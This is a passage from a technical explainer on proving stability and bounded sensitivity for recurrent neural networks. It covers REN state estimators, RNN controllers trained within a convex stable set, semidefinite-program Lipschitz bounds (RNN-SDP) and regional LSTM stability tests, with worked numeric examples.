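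Contraction guarantees that runs of the model approach each other, but not that they approach the true state. Revay and colleagues show that the model's one-step predictions must also be accurate. In their second test, a REN estimates the state of a simulated combustion process at 51 points from a single sensor in the middle. If each one-step prediction is wrong by at most ρ, the eventual error of the estimate is at most 2ρ/(1 − α), times a factor that depends on the distance measure used in the proof. With ρ = 0.01, α = 0.8 and a factor of 1, the limit is 0.1. The REN's estimate started far from the true state and quickly converged to it, whereas a simulation without the sensor data did not.

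### Controllers trained inside a stable set

A controller's stability, like its robustness, doesn't guarantee the same property in the closed loop. For example, the plant xₜ₊₁ = 0.5·xₜ + uₜ is stable without control, since its state halves at each step. Adding the memoryless controller uₜ = −2·xₜ gives xₜ₊₁ = −1.5·xₜ, so any deviation from zero grows in magnitude by half at each step.

In *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*, Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) train a recurrent controller using a proof about the whole loop of controller and plant. The proof treats the plant's state and the controller's memory as one vector and shows that the plant's state shrinks towards zero at a fixed rate from any starting point, provided the controller's memory starts at zero. It replaces each activation function with the region between two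 straight lines through the origin, which have slopes 0 and 1 for tanh.

Training alternates between ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to increase a reward, and a step that moves the weights to the nearest point in a set for which the proof succeeds. The full set of stabilising weights has an irregular shape that makes the nearest point hard to find, so Gu and colleagues use a smaller convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and recompute it after each update.

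They tested the method on six simulated tasks, including several kinds of pendulum, car steering and frequency control in a model of New England's power grid. Their controllers brought the system to rest in every task. In every task except steering, where the car is stable without control, ordinary reinforcement learning left some starting states from which the system diverged. It also achieved a lower final reward in three tasks.

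The method didn't reduce reward, but it needs at least a partial model of the plant, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use. On three tasks, it reached its best reward after a single update, so much of its advantage may come from knowing the plant rather than from restricting the weights. When the plant is nonlinear or partly unknown, the user must also supply a valid limit on how the unknown part behaves.

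Training also takes more computing time, because each projection solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must not have negative eigenvalues. The number of unknowns grows with the square of the controller's size, and solving time usually grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the size of a large controller could therefore multiply the time per update by about 64. The finished controller runs as fast as any other of its size.

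### Bounding the sensitivity of a trained network

Semidefinite programs can also measure a network after training. In September 2025, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, presented RNN-SDP, which computes an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

change in the last output ≤ L × combined change in all inputs and the starting state

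The combined change is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. Measuring only the last output avoids the underestimate that a ratio over the whole sequence can give. Suppose two inputs change by 4 and 3, and the two outputs by 5 and 0. The ratio over the whole sequence is 5/5 = 1. But the first output depends only on the first input, so its true ratio is 5/4 = 1.25.

RNN-SDP unrolls the network and describes each activation by its lowest and highest slope, which are 0 and 1 for tanh. It then searches for the smallest L that can be proved from these slopes. The result covers one sequence length, so a limit for every output up to step 100 requires solving 100 such problems. Ruling out growth after step 100 also requires the network to be stable, and Hamelbeck and Schiffer kept the norm of the recurrent weights below 1 during training.

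They tested 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. For each network, they compared the proven upper limit on sensitivity with the highest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. For a single step, the limit was less than 1% higher on average. For long sequences, the gap was about 30%. They attribute this larger gap mainly to approximation error that builds up over the steps, not to a poor search. Ten million random tests found much lower sensitivities than the gradient search did, especially on long sequences.

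Sensitivity was highest for short sequences. The same is true of the example with norms 0.8 and 0.5, where the proof gives an L for the hidden state of at most √(0.5² + 0.8²) = 0.94 after one step but only 0.83 after many, because the starting state no longer matters. If a controller restarts the model before every command, the limit never falls to 0.83. The sensitivity limits for RENs compare runs with different inputs and ignore the effect of a wrong starting state.

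Hamelbeck and Schiffer report no running times and no comparison with earlier upper bounds, so it is unclear whether RNN-SDP is faster or tighter than other methods. The matrix in the program grows with the length of the sequence. With three inputs, 20 hidden units and 100 steps, it would have 2,320 rows. Limiting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 made the bounds only 1.1% tighter on average.

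### Stable networks that fail the tests

All the conditions in this section are sufficient but not necessary, so they reject some networks that are in fact stable. One reason is the way they measure distance. Take two units:

a becomes φ(0.5a + 2b + input)

b becomes φ(0.5b + input)

The norm of the recurrent weights is about 2.1, so the network fails the simple test. Yet when two runs receive identical inputs, any difference in b at least halves at each step, and once that difference is gone, any difference in a at least halves too. A proof can succeed by giving differences in b ten times the weight of differences in a. If the runs differ by p in a and q in b, the weighted total is p + 10q. After one step, it is at most 0.5p + 2q + 10 × 0.5q = 0.5p + 7q, which is no more than 0.7 times the old total. The matrix inequalities behind RENs and the controllers of Gu and colleagues allow such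 weightings, so they cover more networks than the norm test does.

Another reason is that global conditions allow for states the network never reaches. Regional conditions avoid this by proving stability only for starting states in a certain region. In *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025) derive regional conditions for the incremental stability of LSTMs. They first assume that entries of the hidden state can be as large as 1 and compute the highest possible gate values. These values limit the cell state, which gives a tighter limit on the hidden state. Repeating the calculation with the tighter limit shrinks the region further. A run that starts in any of these regions stays there as long as the inputs remain in their permitted range.

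Suppose an LSTM has one unit, no offsets, and inputs between −1 and 1. Each gate has an input weight of 0.1 and a recurrent weight of 0.3, and the candidate's corresponding weights are 0.15 and 0.85. The test combines the limits into a single number, which must be below 1 for the LSTM to pass.

| Round | Assumed limit on hidden state | Highest gate value | Limit on cell state | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
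| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The network fails in the first round and passes in the second. The proof then applies only if the cell state starts between −0.65 and 0.65 and the hidden state between about −0.32 and 0.32. Yoshihara and colleagues don't consider this a practical limitation, since LSTMs usually start with both states at zero. Inputs outside the permitted range are a bigger concern, because a faulty sensor could produce them. Clipping every input to the range before it reaches the network would solve this.

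Repeating the calculation for 20 LSTMs with random weights lowered the test value by 32% on average, and all 20 then passed. The method also gives an upper limit on recovery time, the number of steps the output needs to return to normal after a disturbance ends. Repeating the calculation tightened this limit much less for LSTMs trained to predict the water level in a two-tank system than for the random networks. Yoshihara and colleagues also added a training penalty that lowers the test value. A stronger penalty shortened recovery but increased the prediction error.

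They expect both the accuracy loss and the looseness of the recovery estimate to get worse in tasks that need long memory. For some of these tasks, a better condition would not help. The network in the earlier web-shop example has to remember whether a session began with a login. If it were incrementally stable, the hidden states for two sessions that differ only in their first symbol would get ever closer together, and the network could not keep their scores apart by any fixed margin. A network that does this job reliably for sessions of any length is therefore not incrementally stable, so a sound test has to reject it.
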